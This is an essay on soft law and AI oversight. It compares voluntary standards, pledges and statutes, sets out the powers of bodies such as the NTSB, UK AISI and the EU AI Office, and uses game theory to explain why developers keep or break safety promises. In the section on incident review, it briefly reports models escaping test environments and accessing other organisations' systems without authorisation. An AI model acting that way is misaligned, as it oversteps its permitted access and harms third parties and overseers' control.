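# Soft law in AI safety: which oversight functions work without enforcement power

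## What soft law is and what AI oversight consists of

Soft law consists of rules and expectations about conduct that no public authority can directly enforce. It includes technical standards, official guidelines, codes of conduct and companies' public promises. Lawyers first used the term in international law, for instruments such as resolutions of the UN General Assembly, and later applied it to domestic law. Hard law consists of legally binding rules whose breach can bring orders, penalties or liability.

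Much of the supervision of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rests on soft law. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, sign pledges with governments, adopt voluntary standards and choose to let public bodies test their models. People disagree about how much these arrangements can achieve. This is hard to settle in general, partly because "soft" covers several kinds of weakness and "oversight" covers several jobs.

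### Three dimensions of bindingness

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a widely used way to analyse how soft a legal arrangement is. It comes from the study of treaties and describes arrangements by three properties. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds an actor, so that others can judge the actor's conduct by the general rules and procedures of a legal system. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties such as courts or agencies have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules.

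Obligation, precision and delegation each come in degrees. Obligation runs from unconditional duties, through duties with escape clauses and exhortations, down to texts whose signatories expressly deny any intent to be bound. Precision is lowest in provisions so general that nobody can tell whether a given act complies. Delegation is highest where courts hand down binding decisions or an agency enforces binding regulations, lower where a body can only monitor and publicise, and lowest where it only hosts negotiations. The three can in principle vary independently, but Abbott and colleagues observe that in practice strong delegation almost never exists without legal obligation.

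Their model of hard law is a US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant. It binds everyone in the country, the cap is a definite quantity, and courts and agencies interpret and enforce it. A vague statute can also be hard law. The Sherman Antitrust Act prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade" without settling much about what that covers, but courts have built up increasingly precise precedent on it. Vagueness is a bigger problem where no third party has the authority to interpret a norm, because the actors it is supposed to govern then interpret it for themselves.

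The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, sits near the soft end. Congress directed NIST to produce it, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but the resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is expressly voluntary. It is meant for every sector and use. It sorts risk management into four groups of activities (govern, map, measure and manage) with many subdivisions, but sets no threshold at which a model counts as unsafe. Delegation is also low, because NIST writes and revises the text but does not judge whether anyone has followed it. NIST does not fully control the text either. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision is under way.

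ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes adopting such a system as "a strategic decision for an organization", so legal obligation is as low as for NIST's framework. The standard is more precise, at least on the surface, with numbered requirements for risk assessment, impact assessment, internal audit and corrective action. But these requirements concern an organisation's procedures, and the standard avoids specific guidance on how to run them, so two companies could both conform while tolerating very different risks.

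The standard differs most from the framework in delegation. DQS, a certification body, describes a two-stage independent audit, then a certificate, then periodic surveillance to maintain it. Abbott and colleagues class technical standards in general as low on delegation. A certifiable standard arguably belongs somewhat higher because an outsider decides whether the company meets it, although the outsider's only sanction is to refuse or withdraw the certificate.

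A company pledge can cover the same subjects as a statute and still rank low on all three dimensions. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a supervising board committee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each signatory has wide room to decide what counts as keeping the promise.

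In any such ranking, a more precise rule is not necessarily stricter. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour, and who might slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a speed limit of 55. They also deliberately left compliance out of all three dimensions, because a definition that included it would make it impossible to ask whether legal form produces compliance.

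They also use "soft" more broadly than most writers on AI do, counting a binding treaty as soft if its language is vague and no institution exists to apply it. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines soft law more narrowly, as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. This narrower sense is more useful for AI, where the practical question is usually what happens when a company declines to do what is expected. The three dimensions still help describe how soft instruments differ from one another.

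### Standards, guidance, codes and commitments

Writers on AI policy use the names of these instruments loosely. The instruments differ mostly in who writes them and what backs them.

A standard is a text that a standards body adopts through a formal committee procedure, usually worded so that someone can check conformity with it. Legal theorists use "standard" to mean nearly the opposite, a general directive such as "do not drive recklessly" whose meaning is worked out case by case. They call a requirement set in advance, such as a speed limit, a "rule". Official guidance is a public body's advice on how to do something well. NIST's framework is guidance, despite the word "Standards" in the agency's name.

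A code of practice turns a general duty or principle into concrete steps for a group of organisations. Its force depends heavily on the law around it. In 2018, a UK House of Lords report quoted by Marchant recommended an ethical code for AI across all sectors that might later become the basis for a statute. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI accompanies an existing statute. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often made to a government, that carries no penalty of its own.

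| Date | Instrument | Issued by | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Official guidance, voluntary |
| July 2023 | White House AI commitments | Seven companies at first, with the US government | Voluntary commitment |
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Voluntary standard, open to certification |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Sixteen companies at first, with the UK and South Korean governments | Voluntary commitment |
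| August 2024 (entry into force) | AI Act | European Union | Binding law, with duties applying in stages |
| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | State of California | Binding statute with civil penalties |
| June 2026 | Executive order on AI innovation and security | US President | Directs federal agencies; voluntary for developers |
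| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies, with the US President | Voluntary commitment |

The same instrument can be hard law for one party and soft law for another. The executive order of June 2026 instructs federal agencies to design a framework for early government access to frontier models, but participation is voluntary for developers, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

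### The Arizona State database and the argument over soft law

The table lists only prominent instruments. Researchers at Arizona State University's Center for Law, Science and Innovation tried to collect every soft law programme on AI governance that had appeared by the end of 2019, and found 634. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant present the database in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* and date about 90% of the programmes to 2017–2019. The public sector created 36% of them, so soft law includes more than industry self-regulation.

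Most of this soft law also took very loose forms. *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same database on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 344 recommendations or strategies (54% of the total) and 158 sets of principles (25%), but only 60 standards (9%) and 16 certification or voluntary programmes. Twelve were voluntary moratoria or bans. About 82% aimed to influence outsiders as well as the organisation that adopted them, which makes it a bigger problem that so few explained how anyone would put them into effect.

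Gutierrez and Marchant report that about 30% of the programmes, or roughly 190, publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. This figure may overstate enforcement, because the categories include third-party verification but also staff training, a dedicated budget and an internal "champion" for the cause, none of which gives outsiders leverage over the organisation. Organisations also may not use the mechanisms they mention. The figure could also be too low, because some organisations may have had procedures that they never published. The collection ends before the frontier developers' pledges of 2023 and after, so the figure is better evidence about the AI ethics documents of the late 2010s than about oversight in 2026.

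Marchant's case for soft law starts with the weaknesses of ordinary regulation. AI changes faster than agencies can make rules, and it cuts across industries and jurisdictions. Organisations can adopt and revise soft instruments quickly, try several at once, and use them across national borders. (Slovenia published ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in May 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), though this was more than two years after the international text.) Marchant quotes a November 2017 tweet in which Elon Musk took the opposing view. Musk wanted AI regulated as food, drugs, aircraft and cars are, because "Public risks require public oversight", and added that abolishing the US aviation regulator would not make flying safer. Marchant accepts the central objection to soft law, that breaking it has no legal consequences, and calls unenforceability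 the approach's "Achilles' heel". Marchant expects responsible actors to comply while others do not, and accepts that companies sometimes use soft law to appear to be dealing with a problem. Marchant defends soft law as a second-best solution that is often, at least at first, the only one available.

That last point was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Marchant expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, except perhaps after a disaster. The EU's AI Act came into force five years later without such a disaster. Where binding rules are politically possible, a defender of soft law has to show that it does a particular job adequately, and the strength of that argument depends on the job.

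### Three oversight functions

In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argue that every law, hard or soft, has a function, mechanisms for fulfilling it, and a body that operates those mechanisms. They apply this to a proposed framework for international AI governance with five components. They think only one, a body with limited enforcement powers to promote compliance with global standards, would require a treaty. States and organisations could set up the other four through soft law: a neutral technical organisation to track which standards are gaining acceptance, tools for certifying conformity, technology to support governance, and a global observatory for AI. This is a proposal, not a record of something that worked, but it is useful because it considers the authority needed for each function separately.

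Three functions make up a large part of AI oversight, and each produces something different. Setting standards produces a rule, such as a requirement to test every new model for its ability to assist in a cyberattack and to add safeguards if the result exceeds a stated level. Such a rule can be binding or voluntary, and the technical work of drafting it is much the same either way.

Reviewing incidents produces a finding. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, and some definitions also include near misses. The reviewer tries to establish what happened and why, and may also recommend changes. A company's own disclosure is only the start of a review. For example, Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. A finding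 would explain how this happened, and someone, preferably from outside the company, would have checked the explanation against the technical records.

Evaluating a model produces a measurement, such as the share of hacking tasks it completes or the time testers need to defeat its safeguards. A pre-release evaluation is one done before the model is available to users. If a model completes 60% of the hacking tasks, someone still needs a rule, written by a regulator or the developer, to decide whether 60% is too many.

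A rule, a finding or a measurement does not by itself stop anyone from doing anything. Ordering a company to withhold a model is a separate act, and none of the three functions includes the authority to do it. The functions also depend on the company's cooperation to different degrees. A committee can draft a decent standard from published research and its members' experience. An investigator usually needs logs and testimony that only the developer can supply, and an evaluator needs the model itself.

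## Four powers an overseer may have or lack

People often describe the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, as an agency without enforcement power. They describe the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, the same way. However, the NTSB can take an airline to court for refusing to hand over maintenance records, while AISI has no legal remedy if a developer refuses to hand over a model. Anyone who cites the NTSB to argue that AI oversight can work without enforcement power therefore has to specify which power the NTSB lacks.

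An overseer may have or lack each of four powers. Information power is legal authority to compel reports, documents, testimony or access to a model. The power to compel a response rests on a duty to respond, which legally obliges the recipient of a recommendation to answer it publicly but not to follow it. Conduct power is legal authority to order, block, restrict or recall. Penalty power is legal authority to fine or otherwise punish a breach.

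An overseer can use any of these four powers without the developer's consent. Access that a developer grants by contract is therefore not information power, however generous the terms, because the developer chose to sign and can decline to renew.

### The least that counts as each power

At minimum, an information power is the authority to make a binding demand for at least one specified kind of material, where a court or agency can order the recipient to comply. The National Transportation Safety Board's subpoena power is modest but meets this minimum. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Board can require witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States, but it cannot punish someone who disobeys. It has to bring a civil action in a federal district court, which can treat the disobedience as contempt only if the person then defies the court's own order.

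A power to compel information may apply to some parties and not others. The NTSB can order written answers to its questions, but only from government bodies and from those who transport people or property in commerce. Under that wording, it cannot order written answers from an aircraft manufacturer, though it could still subpoena one.

The same title of the U.S. Code also creates a duty to respond. When the NTSB sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to reply in writing. The reply must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for whatever it adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The Board publishes both the recommendation and the reply. The Secretary must also report to Congress each year on the airline recommendations that the department has refused or not yet finished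 adopting.

Airlines and manufacturers have no such duty. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks every recipient to answer within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, but also states, "We can only make recommendations". Until a recipient answers, the Board lists the recommendation as awaiting a response, which puts some pressure on the company but does not oblige it to do anything. At a minimum, a duty to respond must require at least one addressee to answer publicly by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal. A private acknowledgement would not be enough, because outsiders could not compare the reasons with the finding.

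Conduct power is the power to give orders about the activity under supervision, such as how a company trains, tests or releases a model. Even an order that only delays a single release by a week counts. A subpoena also directs someone's conduct, but orders about evidence, such as to produce logs or keep them intact, belong to information power.

By this test the NTSB has no conduct power. The U.S. Code requires it to make regulations on how operators notify it of civil aircraft accidents, but these do not cover how operators maintain their aircraft. The Board also cannot license anyone. According to a note beside the *Judicial review* section, the code's editors dropped a reference to certificates and permits because the Board has no authority to issue them.

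The Board also hears appeals against enforcement actions by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Coast Guard that involve aviation and mariner certificates, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It can therefore decide whether another agency's order stands. But it cannot begin such a case against an airline that ignored its advice, so it seems reasonable not to count this role as conduct power.

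The Board has limited penalty power. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who breaches certain duties connected with aircraft accidents, including the notification rules, is liable for up to $1,000 for each day the breach continues. The government can sue to collect the money, and the Board can settle for less. This is an example of the weakest kind of penalty power, which is legal authority to impose some disadvantage for a breach or to ask a court to impose one. A thousand dollars a day is trivial for an airline, and the penalty doesn't apply to rejecting a recommendation. Knowing that an overseer has penalty power is therefore of little use without knowing what it can penalize.

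The four powers are distinct, even though information power depends on the threat of punishment. A subpoena is backed by contempt of court, and without some consequence behind it, it would be only a request. But a court can punish an airline only for withholding a record from the NTSB, not for reading the Board's report and changing nothing. A legislature can allow the first kind of punishment without the second, as Congress did when it designed the Board.

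### Five bodies compared

The grid below applies these minimum definitions to five bodies.

| Body | Legal basis | Information power | Duty to respond | Conduct power | Penalty power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Act of Congress | Yes, by subpoena through the courts | Binds the Transportation Secretary, not companies | No | Narrow: accident-related duties only |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order, 2021 | No | No | No | No |
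| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department; no statute of its own | No | No | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department announcement, 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, 2024, and the AI Act | Yes | No general duty | Yes | Yes |

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of officials and private experts that reviewed major cyber incidents. President Biden established it by executive order, modeled loosely on the NTSB but without the NTSB's subpoena power. Greene (2025), who led the drafting of the order and later sat on the board, confirms in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that it could not compel a company to cooperate. The Trump administration dismissed the members in January 2025 but left the order in place. It had not appointed replacements when Greene wrote that September.

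It was up to Congress to give the board subpoena power. In January 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Department of Homeland Security wanted the board to have this power, and that people had doubts about giving investigative authority to members, some of whom worked full-time for private firms. Greene would add a limited power to compel cooperation, possibly subject to approval by outside officials, and expects that companies would resist less if they knew it existed. That is an insider's prediction, and the board's best-known review, of an intrusion at Microsoft, relied on voluntary cooperation. Greene also says that during a later intrusion, companies worried that the federal cyber agency helping them respond would share what they said with the board. Subpoena power might make this problem worse, and any body that both assists companies and investigates them is likely to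 face it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of a government department, so it has no founding statute that could give it powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), observing that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company's safety assessment differs from the government's. Information power would address access and disclosure. Securing action in a disagreement takes conduct power, because AISI may already have all the information it needs and the company simply interprets it differently.

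The lack of any guarantee has already mattered. In October 2026, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that AISI had "once again" received access to major US models before release.

An earlier British promise shows how easily people confuse legal status with legal power. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. Such an Act could make AISI harder to abolish without giving it any more of the four powers in the grid.

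The select committee would instead give the powers to a separate regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require outside checks of developers' safety claims, halt dangerous training runs and tests, hold back or ban a model's deployment, and shut down services whose risks nobody can control. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide what risks society should accept. This resembles the American split between the NTSB, which investigates, and the FAA, which regulates. The regulator is still a proposal. At the end of November 2026, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

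The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's American counterpart and is part of NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute. His announcement gave it the job of developing voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, but these tasks give it no authority over companies.

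NIST has information power in building investigations. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, its teams can enter the site of a building collapse and subpoena evidence about the cause, even though NIST has no authority to regulate builders. A standards agency can therefore have information power, but Congress has not given CAISI the equivalent for AI models.

The EU AI Office is the only body in the table with substantial powers over companies. Strictly, the AI Act gives these powers to the European Commission, which acts through the Office. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and require changes or restrictions under Article 93. A provider that refuses can be fined, even under Article 93, which uses the word "request". The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these powers. It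 contains no general duty to answer the Office's recommendations in public, but the Office has less need for one than the NTSB does because it can follow up advice with a binding measure.

The Office does not supervise all AI in Europe. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that the Act divides enforcement between the Office and national market surveillance authorities. They argue that AI agents, which act with little human supervision, blur the line between the Office's responsibilities and those of the national authorities. An overseer that has every power on paper may therefore still be unsure whether it is responsible for a given case.

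### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the Act came fully into force that September. It is a useful hard case because it is a statute that imposes a duty on companies but contains no fines.

Article 7 requires businesses that develop or provide AI products and services, or that use AI in their work, to cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. Research institutions and the public need only endeavour to cooperate. The article does not specify what cooperation involves.

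Under Article 13 of the Act, the government draws up guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, it gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights, and considers countermeasures. It uses this work to give companies guidance, advice and information. An AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the Prime Minister, drafts a national plan and can ask private parties for help when it has a particular need.

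Suppose a company's image generator produces sexual images of real people. Officials can study the problem, ask the company how the system works and advise it to add safeguards. If the company declines, it has arguably breached its duty to cooperate, but the Act gives officials no power to issue orders, inspect the company or fine it. Naming the company publicly might fall under "information", though the Act sets out no procedure for it. Other Japanese law, such as criminal and privacy law, still applies and carries its own sanctions.

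Whether this is soft law depends on which feature of law you think matters. On the three dimensions that Abbott and colleagues use, the duty scores fairly high on obligation, since it comes from parliament and uses the word "must". It scores low on precision, and low on delegation because nobody has the job of ruling on breaches. If soft law means rules that no public authority can directly enforce, Article 7 is soft law in statutory form, and the Headquarters' row in the grid would be empty.

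The Act may well work in practice through the informal advice that Japanese officials have long used to steer companies, which take a risk if they ignore it. But officials have no legal power to enforce this advice. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act makes compliance with such guidance voluntary and forbids officials to treat a company unfavourably for declining it.

### A duty without a penalty, and a club that can expel

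A law might require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days but set no fine for failing to do so. The overseer still has information power if it can ask a court to order the developer to report, much as the NTSB has it through its subpoenas. If nobody can obtain such an order, the duty is soft law even though it appears in a statute.

Legislatures do impose duties with no stated penalty, mostly on public bodies. The section on the Transportation Secretary's replies sets no fine for a late reply. The NTSB has had a similar duty since 2024. If it has not finished an accident report within two years, it must explain why to Congress and then report progress every 90 days. Congress can put pressure on an agency through its budget and in hearings. It has less routine leverage over a private company, so the success of such duties inside government is weak evidence that they would work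 on developers.

A reporting duty also has to bind the party that has the information. The UK plans of October 2026 included looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that any reporting duty might apply only to the victims, meaning operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. A hospital can report that an AI agent broke into its systems, but it usually cannot report what is in the developer's logs about why the agent did so.

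By the definition above, a voluntary scheme has no penalty power even if its organisers can expel members that break its rules. Expulsion can hurt, but the organisers' authority comes from the member's agreement to join. They can take away only what membership provided, so a non-participant has nothing to lose.

A private body's power to expel members carries the force of law when the law makes membership a condition of doing business. Most US securities brokers that deal with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. An AI scheme could move in the same direction if, for instance, governments bought models only from its members, although expelled developers could still sell to everyone else.

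### The least power each function needs

Readers can use the grid to ask how little power someone needs to set standards, review incidents or evaluate models. The answer depends partly on which companies the work has to cover. AISI can evaluate a model without any powers if the developer hands it over. Evaluating every frontier model, including those of developers who would rather not take part, is harder and may fall in a different row of the grid.

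More than one power may also be sufficient for a given function, because one power can sometimes substitute for another. Drug regulators obtain trial data largely without subpoenas, since a manufacturer must submit the data to get permission to sell a drug. The authority to withhold approval is a conduct power, but here it also gets the regulator information. An evaluator of AI models could likewise get access through a right to demand the model or through a rule that no untested model may be sold. Information powers substitute less well for conduct powers. An overseer that can demand any information but cannot give orders may learn that a model is dangerous and then have to persuade the developer to hold it back.

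An overseer can sometimes rely on a power that another body holds. The NTSB cannot ground aircraft, but the FAA can, and airlines know that the FAA may turn an NTSB recommendation into a binding rule.

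## Why companies follow rules that no one enforces

Companies also follow many rules that no regulator is likely to make compulsory. How long they continue depends largely on whether one company would gain by breaking the rule while its rivals kept it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to distinguish the cases where it would gain from those where it wouldn't.

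### A rule that sustains itself

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each pick one of two formats for reporting incidents. If they pick the same one, each can search the other's reports and learn from the other's failures. The table shows invented payoffs for illustration, with A's first in each cell and B's second.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
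| A uses format 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developers A and B both use format 1, A gets a payoff of 3 and would get only 1 by switching alone. The same is true for B, so both keep using format 1 without enforcement. If both used format 2, they would also stay there, even though both prefer format 1, because neither would gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. A standards body can help a great deal just by publishing one format and getting everyone to notice it.

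This result covers only the format. A developer can use the common format for minor faults and still leave out an embarrassing one, and that temptation is more like the one in the next game.

### A rule that each company gains by breaking

Suppose instead that both developers have promised to spend a month on safety tests before each release. If both test, neither gains a lead. If only one tests, the other reaches customers a month earlier. If both skip the tests, neither gains a lead and both run a higher risk of a costly accident.

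| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A skips | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B tests, company A gets 5 by skipping tests and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. A does better by skipping in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to test does not by itself change the payoffs.

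A penalty for skipping tests can change these incentives. Without one, a developer gains 2 by skipping if its rival tests (5 instead of 3) and 1 if its rival also skips (1 instead of 0). An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. With an expected penalty between 1 and 2, each developer would test if it expected the other to skip, and skip if it expected the other to test, so the likely outcome is that only one of them tests.

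The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If an overseer catches one skipped test in four, the fine has to exceed 8 for the expected penalty to exceed 2, the most the developer could gain by skipping the test. If the overseer catches half of them, a fine just above 4 is enough. An overseer with better information can therefore rely on a smaller penalty, but if there is no penalty, even certain detection doesn't change the payoffs.

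### Repeated play and a race to release

Developers release one model after another, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each tests its models until the other skips testing, and then never tests again. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one.

Testing every time is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Skipping now earns 5, then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Testing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, or *w* ≥ 0.5. When *w* is 0.5, both are worth 6. At 0.8, testing is worth 15 and skipping 9. At 0.3, testing is worth about 4.3 and skipping about 5.4, so a company does better by breaking its promise to test.

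The weight a developer gives to later rounds depends on its patience and on the chance that there will be a comparable next round. A race to release lowers that chance. If a developer values next year's payoff at 80% of this year's, but thinks there is only a 60% chance that the contest will still be open by then, its weight is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, which is too low for it to follow the rule. A developer would give later rounds almost no weight if it expects that whichever company first builds a much stronger model will stay ahead for good.

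A race may also raise the prize for getting ahead. If skipping tests while the other company tests earned 9 instead of 5, testing would last only at a weight of 0.75 or more. Slow detection also raises the required weight. If B needs two rounds to find out that A has been skipping, A collects 5 twice before B retaliates, and the weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

Placing a high weight on future payoffs makes testing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two developers that each expect the other to skip testing will both skip it, however patient they are. With more than two developers, retaliation is also hard to target, because a company that stops testing in response to one rival also puts the rivals that still test at a disadvantage.

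### Reputation, customers, insurers and staff

Any private loss worth more than 2 to a developer that skips would have the same effect as a fine. Part of the threat of law works this way, as do several pressures that don't involve government.

The most obvious reason companies follow unenforced rules is to protect their reputations, but reputations suffer only from misconduct that outsiders can see, and a voluntary code may make it harder to see. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), observe that companies left to themselves respond to public pressure in different ways, which helps outsiders tell the careful from the careless. When all companies display the same code, it hides those differences behind what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". After an accident, a member can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A careless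 company may thus have more to gain from joining than a careful one.

Large customers can put more pressure on AI companies than the public can, because they can ask for proof as a condition of a contract. But they mostly care about harm to themselves. A bank buying an AI model will want to know whether it leaks account data, but has much less reason to pay for tests of whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

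Insurers have more reason to look at harm to outsiders, since they may have to pay for it. Their influence depends on whether a company needs insurance and whether the insurer can tell a safe client from a dangerous one. An insurer also has little financial reason to care about damage beyond its policy limit, which is a serious gap for the catastrophic risks that most concern AI safety researchers.

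Staff can make a promise harder to break by objecting, leaving or talking to outsiders, and they can also make keeping it routine. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how this works in governments that have signed treaties. Once a rule exists, a bureaucracy normally follows it, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues. People who helped write a rule may also feel its failure as their own, as Chayes and Chayes note of the officials who drafted the postwar trade agreement and then ran it for most of a decade. An AI company that hires a testing team and includes its work in the release schedule probably gets some of the same effect. But management can disband the team or give it less time, and the effect weakens as commercial pressure grows.

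### Shared fate within an industry

Companies sometimes also have reason to care about how their rivals behave. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that an entire industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public blamed chemical companies in general. King and Lenox report industry polling in which favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, finds that such codes have appeared in industries that citizens and government see as unsafe or untrustworthy.

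Companies that share a reputation have more reason to set up a safety code than to obey it. A chemical company benefits when the industry's reputation improves even if it spends nothing on safety itself, so the companies again face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to leave the spending to the others. A very large company, such as King and Lenox's example of DuPont, may pay for improvements anyway because its own reputation makes up so much of the industry's.

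Companies can also protect their reputations more cheaply by influencing public opinion without reducing the hazard. King and Lenox contrast chemical companies with a community of fishermen, who suffer directly if they overfish. Companies that share a fate can also join together to resist regulation. The US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in 2011 that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, had for years opposed requiring offshore operators to have a complete safety management system. The US government announced a mandatory system only after the 2010 blowout, almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach.

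### Does high compliance show that enforcement is unnecessary?

Scholars of international relations have debated the same question about treaties, which legally bind states but usually have no strong enforcer. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes assume that states tend to comply. Their reasons are that reconsidering every obligation from scratch takes considerable resources, that states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and that officials accept that they ought to keep agreements. They call this an assumption because they think nobody could prove it with statistics. For example, they ask how one should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

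In their view, states rarely violate treaties deliberately. Far more often, a treaty is ambiguous, a state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the required changes take time. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions, for example, must get power stations and motorists to change what they do, which takes money and technical skill. If they are right, punishment is mostly the wrong response, and clarifying the rules, offering technical help and making conduct more transparent would achieve more.

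Both ambiguity and incapacity have counterparts in AI. A developer may promise to keep spies from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but lack the security skills to do it. On ambiguity, Chayes and Chayes describe a unit of lawyers in the US Defense Department that checked whether tests of space-based missile defences complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on such terms. A developer is in much the same position when it decides privately whether a model has passed under its own safety policy.

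Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is generally high and that enforcement has had little to do with it. They argue that enforcement may still matter, because without it states may sign only treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They give the example of a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because the orchestras in her district make as few mistakes as those elsewhere, even though the district has cut rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras may have kept their mistakes low by switching to easier pieces.

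Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as the difference between what it requires and what states would otherwise have done. They model two states that each start with tariffs of 100% and give next period's payoff a weight of 0.95. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% tariff cut. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but as in the testing game, a larger temptation needs a larger penalty.

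Their historical evidence supports the same conclusion. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, close to what both sides already planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. As trade agreements became more demanding, states strengthened enforcement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a case could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation automatically unless the offending country changes its practice or pays compensation.

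Downs and colleagues also doubt that confusion explains most violations. Under the naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington after the First World War, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, which is hard to attribute to ambiguity.

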